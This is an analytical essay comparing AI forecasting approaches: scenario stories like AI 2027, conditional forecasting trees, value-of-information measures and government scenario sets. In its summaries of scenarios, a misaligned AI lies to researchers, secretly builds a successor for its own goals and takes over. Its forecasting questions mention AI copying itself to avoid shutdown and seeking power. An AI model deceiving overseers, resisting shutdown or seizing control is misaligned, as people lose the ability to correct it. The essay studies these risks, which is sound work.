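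In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. After hearing both sides, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. The memo, the leak and the misaligned model are the same in both endings, which diverge only because two committee members vote differently.

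After the vote to continue, Agent-4 secretly designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own goals. Agent-5 wins the government's trust and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the resulting AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. After the vote to slow down, researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut the model down. They replace it with a weaker model whose reasoning they can read, and humans stay in control.

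The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible. They added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. *AI 2027* warns that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, although its authors do think slowing down is the better choice.

A late split lets readers see how much difference the story attributes to one decision, because everything before the vote is the same in both endings. But AI 2027 uses a different method for each ending. The race ending follows from asking what would happen next, while the slowdown ending follows from looking for the most likely way that humans could remain in control. The story therefore doesn't show that a vote to slow down would save humanity. After that vote, the researchers still have to catch Agent-4 lying, its replacement has to be good enough to keep up with China,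 and the people in charge have to resist seizing power for themselves. A full tree would split at each of these points, and some of its branches would end badly despite the vote.

The story also covers only two of the four possibilities the committee faces. The committee does not know whether Agent-4 is misaligned, and it can either continue or slow down. Both endings assume that Agent-4 is misaligned. If it were not, slowing down could give away America's lead for nothing, and a real committee would have to weigh that risk too.

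### Whether an outsider could see the split

The committee's vote has a date and a clear threshold, but a trigger also needs a source outsiders can check. The story has no public record of the vote, so outsiders would have to infer the result from later events.

| 2027 | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| October, in public | OpenBrain says it is adding safety measures | The president and OpenBrain's chief executive say they take safety very seriously |
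| October, inside OpenBrain | Agent-4 keeps working after some quick fixes | Staff cut Agent-4's shared memory, bring in outside researchers and then shut it down |
| November | OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally | The government effectively closes the advanced AI projects of five rival companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain |
| December | Senior officials and members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 | Diplomats debate a pause, a joint project and other options |

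In October the public statements in the two endings are almost interchangeable. The first difference that would be hard to hide comes in November, when the government closes the rivals' projects in one ending. The closures would be evidence of that branch, but not proof, because before the fork the White House plans to take over rivals' data centres if America's lead is threatened, and it could do so after either vote.

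A forecaster could try to use the vote as a trigger by naming public evidence of it, such as a report in a major newspaper, by a set date, that a leading developer has suspended its best model over evidence of misalignment. But if no such report appears, the company may have kept using the model or suspended it in secret. In the story, the public first hears of Agent-4 only because someone leaks a memo.

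The split also comes too late for a near-term tree. The vote takes place 30 months after *AI 2027* came out. An 18-month window starting in April 2025 closes in October 2026, a year before the vote, so *AI 2027* has only a single path in that window.

The trunk does contain points where events could go another way. In February 2027 the president receives a memo with options up to nationalising OpenBrain, and decides to hold off. In March, OpenBrain's models start to reason in a form that people can't read. AI 2027 notes that if the AIs that first automate AI research still think in readable English, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". It omits many other branches that were explored during the writing. For a tree with a root node in December 2026, the February and March points would be more useful splits than the October vote, since both come within four months.

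### Two later stories

Dean wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* over three Sundays and posted it in November 2025. In its much slower trunk, AI companies spend the late 2020s competing for users, whose data they need for training, while China catches up in chipmaking. In 2032 a leading company fully automates its coding, and the story splits into branches that differ in how fast AI improves after that.

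In the fast branch, a new kind of algorithm needs about a thousandth of the data and leads to superintelligence within months. The US is ahead but loses control of the AI. In the slow branch, AI systems learn on the job, and superintelligence is about 18 months away when the branch begins. China overtakes the US with the help of its robots and larger number of researchers, and keeps control.

Each branch therefore settles how fast AI improves, which country wins, and whether people stay in control. Dean thinks the answers are linked. In his view, fast progress favours the US, which starts with more computing power, and leaves little time for safety work. Slow progress gives China time to catch up and gives everybody more time to work out how to control AI. He warns readers not to infer that China is better at preventing an AI takeover. The explanation is plausible, but three questions with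 two answers each have eight combinations, and he wrote two. A conditional probability, like those for spending cuts in the example tree, would show how strong he thinks the link is.

An outsider could observe this split more easily than a committee vote, but only after a delay, because fast and slow progress look much alike in the first few weeks and the company at first keeps the fast branch's new algorithm secret.

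Dean's experience somewhat supports the claim that writing exposes gaps. The exercise made him look into several subjects in more detail. After talking to chipmaking experts, he decided that the story's schedule for China, which had been his median estimate, was closer to his 30th percentile. He also changed his mind about where companies will find data to train robots.

The project's next big scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026), uses the format to recommend a "Plan A" to governments rather than make a forecast. In the scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They make AI research public and monitor each other's data centres, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

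The AI Futures Project recommends that governments adopt the plan and predicts what would follow if they did. In a tree, this would mean describing what follows on one branch without claiming that the world is likely to take it. Kokotajlo has revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, and explained why on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast.

*AI 2040* also contains four alternatives, Plans B, C, D and S, which cover the main ways the US could respond to superintelligence or fail to. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's launch post, an author explained that these are less detailed and end ambiguously. Dean had already used the name Plan C for a world in which the leading company gives up much of its lead for safety but the government does little. One reader described Plan S as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. In the launch post discussion, an author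 called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

*AI 2040* has five plans, so it comes closer to a tree than the other two stories. Its main split is also the easiest to observe, because two governments could hardly inspect each other's data centres in secret. But a branch that covers more than a decade in detail is hard to compare with one that trails off, and readers will probably remember Plan A best whether or not it is the best plan.

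### Testing a policy by writing it into a story

By the end of October 2025, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* had explained the project's reasons for writing Plan A as a story. In this method, called *scenario scrutiny*, people who propose a policy write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. If they can't, the proposal probably has a flaw. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning nobody could serve their own interests better by acting differently.

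The AI Futures Project applies the test to a law that makes AI developers liable for harm. Suppose the law is in force in the autumn of 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario. If OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, it may lose control of the system, but if it stops, DeepCent takes the lead. The law may have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it does little to resolve this choice. A supporter could answer that the law is meant for another danger, such as criminals misusing AI, where the courts will still be there to award damages. The project welcomes that answer because the two sides can then discuss which future is more likely.

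Other proposals fail earlier. People who want to "beat China" often have no plan for the months after America wins. Retraining programmes assume that displaced workers can move into other jobs, but AI that can do all office work might soon learn those jobs too.

The most convincing example is a mistake the team found in its own draft, in which the US and China agreed to pause AI development before either had an AI that could replace the best programmers. The writers realised that such a deal would be much harder to make robust without technology to check compliance, much of which did not exist yet. They added a crash programme to the story to develop it, and also changed their real-world policy priorities. This is only one case, reported by people who favour the method, and a good critic with a list of questions might have found the same problem.

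Passing the test does not make a policy good. The project compares a scenario to the blueprint in a building firm's bid, which the client should require but which isn't enough to win the contract. Plan A passes only part of the test. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains that America is wise in the story because the writers decided it would be, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart it when doing so benefits them. The story can therefore test whether the deal would last, but not whether an American president would offer it. One reader of the original proposal doubted the value of even asking whether a deal would be an equilibrium, arguing that leaders often act on ego or whim.

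The project also lists some drawbacks of the method. Nobody wants to read a story with sentences like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI", so the story leaves out the probabilities and readers can't tell which parts the writer is sure of. People also tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily picture it, and a writer who has spent months on one future may start to believe in it too much. To counter these problems, the project suggests choosing policies that would work in many worlds, and writing many scenarios that start from different conditions and split at different points.

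### When the trunk fails

Both endings of *AI 2027* depend on the trunk. If AI progress stalls, or if automated coding speeds up research much less than the authors expect, the committee vote on Agent-4 never happens. The story has no residual branch for these cases, though they are quite plausible. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were later, and Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

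A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made a similar objection to Plan A, wishing it had covered in more depth the worlds where AI's ability to improve itself stalls or slows down. Alexander had conceded in his post that if AI brings only a few modest innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of this really matters. But a deal that restricts AI research would still matter in such a world, since it could delay useful inventions without preventing any catastrophe.

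Kokotajlo and colleagues called the story in *AI 2027* one of many possible futures and warned that their forecast was much less certain after 2026. They thought the pace of progress in 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. They also invited readers to write scenarios that branch off wherever they think *AI 2027* first goes wrong, and planned to award thousands in prizes for the best.

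This is a fair reply, and the invitation to critics is useful. Someone who expects progress to stall has to decide when and why, and the answer adds a split to the tree. But the new stories remain separate unless somebody joins them up and estimates how likely each branch is, which is not part of the invitation.

The project has changed the trunk at least once. Several companies were close to the lead at the start of 2026, so AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind. It also reconsiders the slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain simply shuts Agent-4 down. This revision is close to re-rooting, because it replaces an assumption with an observed fact and retells the story from there.

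Dean's story adds a slower trunk, and *AI 2040* adds one in which governments deliberately delay superintelligence. In all of these stories, however, AI eventually surpasses people. The workshop instructions allowed for a future in which nobody builds superintelligence by 2074, so the method could produce a story about a stall. A near-term tree needs such a story and shouldn't rely on volunteers to write it, because the slow branch of the example tree, which includes a complete stall, has a probability of 20%.

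## The case for trees of forecasting questions

A story like *AI 2027* contains dozens of events, and readers can't tell which ones to watch for in the real world. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, start from this problem. They include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified *superforecasters*, people who predict world events unusually accurately. The researchers argue that their field has worked hard on accuracy but paid little attention to which questions are worth forecasting. They think a branch is worth drawing only if learning its outcome would change a forecast that matters.

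### How the institute looked for good questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of finding such branches. Between May 2022 and October 2023 the institute interviewed 24 people for about an hour each, three of them superforecasters and 21 of them experts on AI or on existential risk (dangers that could wipe out humanity or ruin its future). Each first gave a probability for the "ultimate question" of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. That meant the world's population falling below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause.

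The interviewees then thought of events in the next several years that would greatly raise their estimate, picked the best one, and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They repeated this for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The result is a *conditional tree*, in which each event makes the next more or less likely and every path ends at the same ultimate question.

Interviewees had to consider each event at least 10% likely, either as judged from today or given the earlier events in the tree. Otherwise they could fill their trees with dramatic events they didn't expect. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

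Staff then turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, aiming to make each one resolvable. One interviewee had imagined AI blacklisting many people and so locking them out of control of their own lives. The staff's version resolves yes if any of several events happens by 2030, such as AI systems in one country freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

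Eight superforecasters spent about a minute forecasting each of the 75 questions. The institute used these forecasts, along with rankings by staff and collaborators who knew the experts' views, to choose a smaller set of questions for a careful survey. In that survey, the same superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question, and 11 experts each answered a few questions. For comparison, the superforecasters also judged ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting platforms.

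### Measuring what an answer is worth

To compare the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each one's *value of information*, which is how much learning the answer is expected to change a forecast of something else. Call the question c and the ultimate question U. The forecaster gives P(U), P(c), and P(U | c), the probability of U if the answer to c is yes. The probability of U if the answer is no follows from these three. Then

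VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

where D measures how far the new forecast is from the old one:

D(q, p) = q × log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Statisticians call D the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if the forecast stays the same, and it grows as the forecast moves. VOI is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is.

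A forecaster who is already nearly sure about U can't learn much from anything, so VOI is hard to compare between people. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide it by the largest value it could have, which is the value of being told the answer to U itself:

maximum VOI = −P(U) × log₂ P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log₂(1 − P(U))

The *percentage of maximum* is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about U that the answer to c is expected to remove.

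The example tree from 5 December 2026 can serve as an illustration. Let U be a slow year, with a probability of 20%, and let c be a cut in spending guidance by mid-May 2027, with a probability of 17.5%. A cut raises the probability of a slow year to 45.7%, and no cut lowers it to 14.5%. The two values of D are 0.242 and 0.0145, so

VOI = (0.175 × 0.242) + (0.825 × 0.0145) ≈ 0.054

The maximum for a 20% forecast is 0.722, so the spending question removes about 7.5% of the uncertainty. The table compares it with two other things the author could watch. All the probabilities are invented.

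| What the author learns | Chance of yes | Slow year if yes | Slow year if no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the companies cut their spending guidance | 17.5% | 46% | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| Whether the top capability score is 178 or lower on 1 July 2027 | 26% | 53% | 8% | 22% |
| Whether a war cuts off the supply of advanced chips | 1% | 90% | 19% | 2.3% |

The war would change the forecast far more than anything else in the table, but it is so unlikely that the question about it is worth little on average. The question about the July score is worth the most, partly because that score is an early reading of the same index that decides whether the year is slow. The forum post *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends banning questions whose criteria overlap with those of the target. Without that rule, a question can rate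 as very informative when it only restates the target a little earlier.

The measure also doesn't account for how anyone would use the answer. A government might be able to use the spending guidance in May but have no use for a better indicator in December. Regret, which Bruneel and colleagues calculate as the extra cost of making one decision where two were needed, does account for this but is much harder to estimate.

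### What the study found

Among questions that resolve by 2030, the study's questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular platform questions (p = .025, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40). Among questions with later dates, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the study's 13 questions in the comparison were more informative than any of the ten platform questions.

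| Question | Uncertainty removed, superforecasters | Uncertainty removed, experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a million people by 2050 and the world responds ineffectively | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of their money, voting or travel by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system for seeking power by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts agree by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens are feasible and fairly cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
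| No AI with human-like general abilities and good signs of alignment exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Best platform question: OpenAI says by mid-2027 that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | 0.28% | Not asked |

The 3.55% comes mostly from one superforecaster, who gave the lockout a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Under the formula, that answer scores 25% of the maximum. Without it, the question's average would be roughly 0.5%, and the study's questions for 2030 would be about six times as informative as the platform questions instead of nine. The advantage therefore seems real, though its size depends on very few people. The same answer also shows a weakness in the 10% rule, which applied only to the interviewee who proposed an event and not to the people who later judged it.

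The comparison also somewhat favours the study's own questions, because McCaslin and colleagues mostly selected the more promising of their 75 but chose the platform questions for popularity. They note that people on forecasting platforms often pick questions that interest them in their own right. The result suggests that a tree's author shouldn't simply borrow the best-known questions, but it doesn't show that interviews are the only way to find better ones.

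The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable than the overall advantage, because no difference between questions was statistically significant. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction also rose from about 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in a follow-up survey in early 2024, because two of the seven who answered had roughly quadrupled their estimates.

Many of the forecasters found the task hard. If a forecaster thinks a lockout is 30% likely and extinction is 1% likely after a lockout, their overall probability of extinction has to be at least 0.3%. Forecasters' first answers often broke this rule, so the survey software checked for it and asked them to try again.

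The method also takes a lot of work. The institute held more than 20 interviews and wrote 75 questions, but had the resources for careful forecasts on only a few of them. Language models may reduce this work. At a forecasting conference in 2023, participants judged questions written by each other and by a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which. On average, they found the model's questions more informative. The test was very small, but that model is now several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

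The most serious limitation is that nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge there is little evidence that such long-range forecasts are accurate. The first partial test comes in 2030, when the institute could ask the participants for new estimates and see whether they have changed their minds as they said they would.

### When the target is 18 months away

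People can learn little about 2100 from events in the next few years. The experts expected questions resolving by 2030 to remove only 0.63% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 5.9% for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute describes a related project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI spent eight weeks looking for questions that could settle the matter by 2030. One of the best they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would report that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected one of its top questions to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two sides by only about 1.2 points.

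With a target in January 2028, the questions and the target are much closer together, so the author can learn more from an answer. The forecasts are also easier to trust. McCaslin and colleagues note that most studies of forecasting accuracy cover periods of up to two years, long enough to include an 18-month tree. When the 18 months end, the author can see how both the question and the target resolved and ask the forecasters whether they updated as they had predicted.

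The 10% rule is stricter over a short window, because fewer events have at least a 10% chance of happening in 14 months than in several years. The spending cut meets the threshold at 17.5%, but the war over chips does not. Splitting on the cut and not the war seems right for a small tree, as long as the author has a plan for re-rooting it if a war happens.

A short tree also has no obvious ultimate question like extinction, so the author has to choose a target that readers want to know about and that will resolve in time. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios for OpenAI's IPO*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gives an example. The target is OpenAI's market value 90 days after it goes public, and the condition is that OpenAI first releases a model that leads most major benchmarks for four weeks in a row. An investor could use both forecasts. The condition is nearly precise enough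 to be a trigger, but FutureSearch would still have to list the benchmarks.

The institute already surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* dates the panel's fifth round to February 2026. A panel like this could answer the same conditional questions every few months, so an author would not need to recruit new forecasters for each tree.

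### Conditional and causal forecasts

McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, and someone who only wants to know which branch the world is on doesn't need causal links. The rattle in the family's car is a useful indicator that it will fail inspection, whatever causes the rattle, but masking the noise won't help the car pass.

People who want to bring a branch about need a different forecast. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking the AI model Claude Opus 5 about a possible law to pause the training of the most advanced AI in 2026. The model put the chance of an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion at about 62% if the law passed and about 8% if it did not. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and its reasoning was that a reluctant Congress and president would pass it only after some terrible shock. The shock would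 explain both the law and the damage, so the gap between the two estimates doesn't show that a pause would cause disasters.

The two kinds of forecast can differ widely. Suppose a shock has a 10% chance of happening, and Congress passes a pause 20% of the time after a shock and 1% of the time otherwise. Suppose also that the pause helps a little, whether or not a shock came first.

| Situation | Probability | Chance of a disaster |
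|---|---|---|
| Shock and pause | 2% | 60% |
| Shock, no pause | 8% | 70% |
| No shock, pause | 0.9% | 4% |
| No shock, no pause | 89.1% | 5% |

The conditional forecast, written P(disaster | pause), averages over the situations in which a pause happens, and most of those follow a shock. It comes to about 43%, against about 10% without a pause. The causal forecast, written P(disaster | do(pause)), asks what would happen if somebody imposed the pause and left the chance of a shock at 10%:

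P(disaster | do(pause)) = (0.10 × 0.60) + (0.90 × 0.04) = 0.096

P(disaster | do(no pause)) = (0.10 × 0.70) + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.115

The disaster is therefore about four times as likely in worlds with a pause, even though the pause reduces the risk from 11.5% to 9.6%. A senator who read the conditional forecasts as advice would mistakenly vote against the pause.

The institute's own results raise the same problem. If AI locked many people out of their money or their vote by 2030, the experts would on average think extinction 1.9 times as likely as they did when surveyed. This surprised a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, because such a warning could also frighten governments into reducing the danger. The event could be evidence that AI is more dangerous than the experts had thought and still make people safer than they would have been without the warning. So a campaigner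 can't learn from the experts' figure whether preventing the event would lower the risk of extinction.

One remedy is to put the common causes into the tree, as the table does with the shock. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports this suggestion from staff at the institute. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but manageable for an AI system. However, if the author leaves an important common cause off the list of variables, the answer will be wrong even though it looks very thorough.

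FutureSearch takes a simpler approach. It tells its forecaster to imagine advising the decision maker in person and to forecast what would follow from each choice, including how other people would react. The company says this works if a specific person is deciding, has supplied the background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A foundation considering a grant meets all four conditions. Congress fails at least the first, and FutureSearch admits it did not fix the pause example. The conditions are sensible, but the company bases its claim on experience and offers no controlled test of the causal forecasts.

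### AI systems as conditional forecasters

Four questions gave the superforecasters 16 combinations to judge, and an AI system could judge thousands. Alexander says AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions about whether something will happen by a certain date. Hatch objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that one of the main comparisons, the institute's ForecastBench, uses human forecasts that are two years old and concern different questions. Hatch works for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions. His objection does not apply to the Metaculus Cup, a tournament Alexander also cites.

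Progress on conditional questions has been slower. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system whose accuracy on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters', but it handled only unconditional yes-or-no questions. Its developers expected conditional ones to need significant additional work. When the institute tested AI models on conditional questions around late 2025, the models did much worse than on ordinary ones and did not seem to fully grasp the idea. In November 2026, staff told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and that AI was probably still behind the top superforecasters. They would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person.

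Real events are a poor test of this skill because only one branch happens. The institute therefore uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which players build rival empires. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) introduced the method in June. Computer-controlled players play the game to turn 60, and the forecaster gets a written report of the position. The researchers then continue the game from the saved position to see what happens.

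In *ForecastBench-Sim*, a fuller study published in November under the same main title, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed each of eight games 1,000 times from turn 60. The replays differ only in the game's random events, so they show how likely each outcome was. If an empire goes to war in 400 replays and loses a city in 100 of those, the correct conditional forecast of losing a city, given a war, is 25%. To measure causal effects, researchers can edit the saved game and play on from there. In the June pilots, they changed an empire's government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold.

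In the November study, 24 AI models made a forecast, learned one true fact about what happened later in the game, and forecast again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the second forecast was no more accurate than the first. The average error was equivalent to being off from the true probability by about 34 points. A base rate from other Freeciv games, calculated without the new fact, was off by about 25 points, and no model beat it.

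This result is weaker evidence against conditional forecasting than it sounds. A forecaster who knew the true probability of each outcome but ignored the new fact would have missed by only about 12 points. Most of the models' error therefore came from poor estimates of how Freeciv games usually go, and they did no better than the base rate on comparable questions without a condition. Lee and colleagues also ran the models at the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could choose one, and did not use the specialised systems that forecasting companies sell. The second forecasts were clearly worse only on the 56 questions where the fact and the outcome concerned the same series of numbers, and were slightly better on the other 344.

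The models did better on a causal question about vaccines. The researchers simulated an epidemic among 5,000 people, told the models that a quarter, half or 90% of the people would be vaccinated on day 21, and asked how many new infections would follow. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and the more capable models were generally more accurate. Vaccines have a large effect, and textbooks explain well how they work, so the result may not carry over to questions about the effect of a law on AI. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which also uses Freeciv, warns that good scores do not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

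An AI system that fills in a tree may also overestimate rare events. The November study included Freeciv events that happened in about 2% of replays on average, and the models' average forecasts for them ranged from 13% to 34%. If a model made the same mistake with the war over chips, a 1% risk could pass the 10% rule and get its own split. An author can make this less likely by giving the model base rates and checking its smallest probabilities by hand.

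A tree's author can also add an irrelevant condition to a question, such as the result of a football match, and see whether the forecast moves. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test in the June pilots. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 a placebo, a condition that should have made no difference, and its error stayed almost the same (0.165 on their scale, against 0.169 without the condition). With a real change to a republic, the error rose to 0.360.

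## The case for scenario sets without probabilities

A conditional forecast is only as good as its probabilities, and many government planners doubt that anyone can supply good ones for advanced AI. They instead write *scenario sets*, which describe a handful of plausible futures without ranking them. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists the usual standards for such a set. Each scenario must be possible and consistent, matter to the reader's decision, and challenge the reader's expectations, but it doesn't have to be likely. The scenarios must also differ in structure, so that none is just a variation on another.

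### Preparing without agreeing on the odds

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue for preparation over prediction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report aimed mainly at US officials. They first show how unstable the forecasts are. In one large survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, and rewording a question can move such answers by 10 to 15 years. Nobody can tell which forecasters are reliable, because artificial general intelligence has not arrived.

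Defence planners disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they prepare for one because it is plausible, would have severe consequences and would demand a lot of preparation. Sarma and colleagues want agencies to treat AI scenarios the same way, including those in which very capable AI arrives soon. They think forecasts should help planners decide which scenarios to consider, and that planners shouldn't optimise for a single date.

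Scenario sets without probabilities also show how much each policy depends on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. A government needs officials who can evaluate AI systems whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, and a government can reasonably wait to see how jobs change only if it is not.

A measure that costs C and would prevent a loss of L in one scenario pays for itself on average if the scenario's probability is higher than C / L. A measure that costs $10 million and prevents a loss of $1 billion breaks even at 1%, so officials who disagree about whether the probability is 5% or 40% can still agree to pay for it. If the measure costs $200 million, it breaks even at 20%, and they have to settle their disagreement first. The planners are right about cheap precautions against large losses, but they need at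 least a rough probability to justify an expensive one. Sarma and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they warn that the threat of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

Choosing which scenarios to prepare for also involves judging how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that AI will keep improving, and they don't develop a scenario of long stagnation, although they consider another AI winter plausible.

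### Five British futures for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a scenario set for officials in every department. It updates a 2023 set that the office built with more than 70 experts. They chose five *critical uncertainties*, questions that are very important to the future of AI and have very uncertain answers, and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030. This made 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The office checked every outcome against every other and removed the implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. The experts then voted to choose the five most diverse and informative.

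For the 2026 edition, the office kept these uncertainties but split one into two separate questions, how widely people use AI and how many jobs it replaces. It rewrote the evidence using desk research, workshops and peer review. The advisers and reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Diane Coyle.

Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each of the six axes. The ends of an axis mark the limits of what the office considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means much better AI than in 2026. The table shows the scores of the two most different scenarios.

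| Axis | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 | Slow Burn | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities | 1 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best AI | Many compete, and everyone can afford the best AI | 3 | 2 |
| Security | AI often evades control, and misuse is severe | AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer and milder | 4 | 1 |
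| Adoption | People use AI regularly but give it little autonomy | Businesses use AI throughout and give it wide autonomy | 1 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly helps workers | AI mainly replaces workers | 1 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Countries compete but agree on shared standards | 3 | 1 |

The other three scenarios lie between these two in capability. Progress is as slow in Open Frontier as in Slow Burn, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best, which spreads both the economic benefits and the misuse. AI can automate most remote work in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, many people lose their jobs and much of the profit goes abroad.

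The Government Office for Science's scenarios assume that the UK government does nothing, so that officials can add a policy and ask what it would change. The office recommends three exercises: testing a policy against all five futures, choosing a desired future and working backwards to the present, and adding a shock to see what fails. It does not estimate how likely any scenario is.

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set by extending the three scenarios with the most advanced AI further into the future and testing them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. It dropped both slow scenarios because it considered how the health system uses advanced AI a more important question than whether such AI will exist. That may be sensible for finding weaknesses in a health policy, but it treats rapid progress as certain, which is a stronger claim than most forecasters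 would make. A probability of even 20% for the slow scenarios would have given the department a reason to keep one.

The office's own findings also contain hints about how likely some scenarios are. For example, it expects the market for the most advanced AI to stay highly concentrated, but in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at the frontier.

### Ten endings from nine yes-or-no questions

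*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios. It classifies them by whether AI research speeds itself up or progress is gradual, and by whether one actor dominates development or several compete. Each scenario has two endings.

More questions underlie these two variables. Between August 2024 and April 2025, CFG listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It left out job losses, for instance, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

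Each of the nine is a yes-or-no statement, and most have definite thresholds. "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, and "clear front-runner" means that one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Nine such statements have 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty experts, none from industry, then commented on the drafts. The team had first assumed that a US-China arms race would end in open conflict, but after the comments it added an ending with a long, tense stand-off.

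Each scenario's two endings share the same text until an event separates them, so the set is partly a tree. In the scenario called Plateau, AI progress is slowing when a fictional company, FrontierAI, starts one last huge training run in early 2027, with five times the computing power of any public model. In the ending "A bright winter", the run produces only modest gains and AI shares fall sharply, but people keep finding good uses for existing AI. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. An open-weight developer matches the result four months later, outsiders remove the safeguards from its model in December, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

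This split occurs within the period the example tree covers, but CFG gives no trigger for it, and a real company might not disclose disappointing results.

CFG considered giving the scenarios likelihoods but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously and think about the decisions that could lead there. It also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policy. That is reasonable in a set of warnings, but a reader who took the ten endings for a fair sample of possible futures would overestimate the danger of open models.

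### An outlook that changes with the evidence

The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* is a scenario set with probabilities and regular updates. Its three projections cover 36 months and differ only in how fast AI improves. The August 2026 version assigns 5% to Plateau, 50% to Continued Pace and 45% to Accelerated Pace. Unlike the British scenarios, these are meant to cover every possibility without overlapping, like the branches at a split in a scenario tree.

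The institute follows several signals for each of four drivers: new AI designs, the reliability of AI agents, the automation of research, and robotics. The table gives examples of what the institute would expect under each projection and its reading in August 2026.

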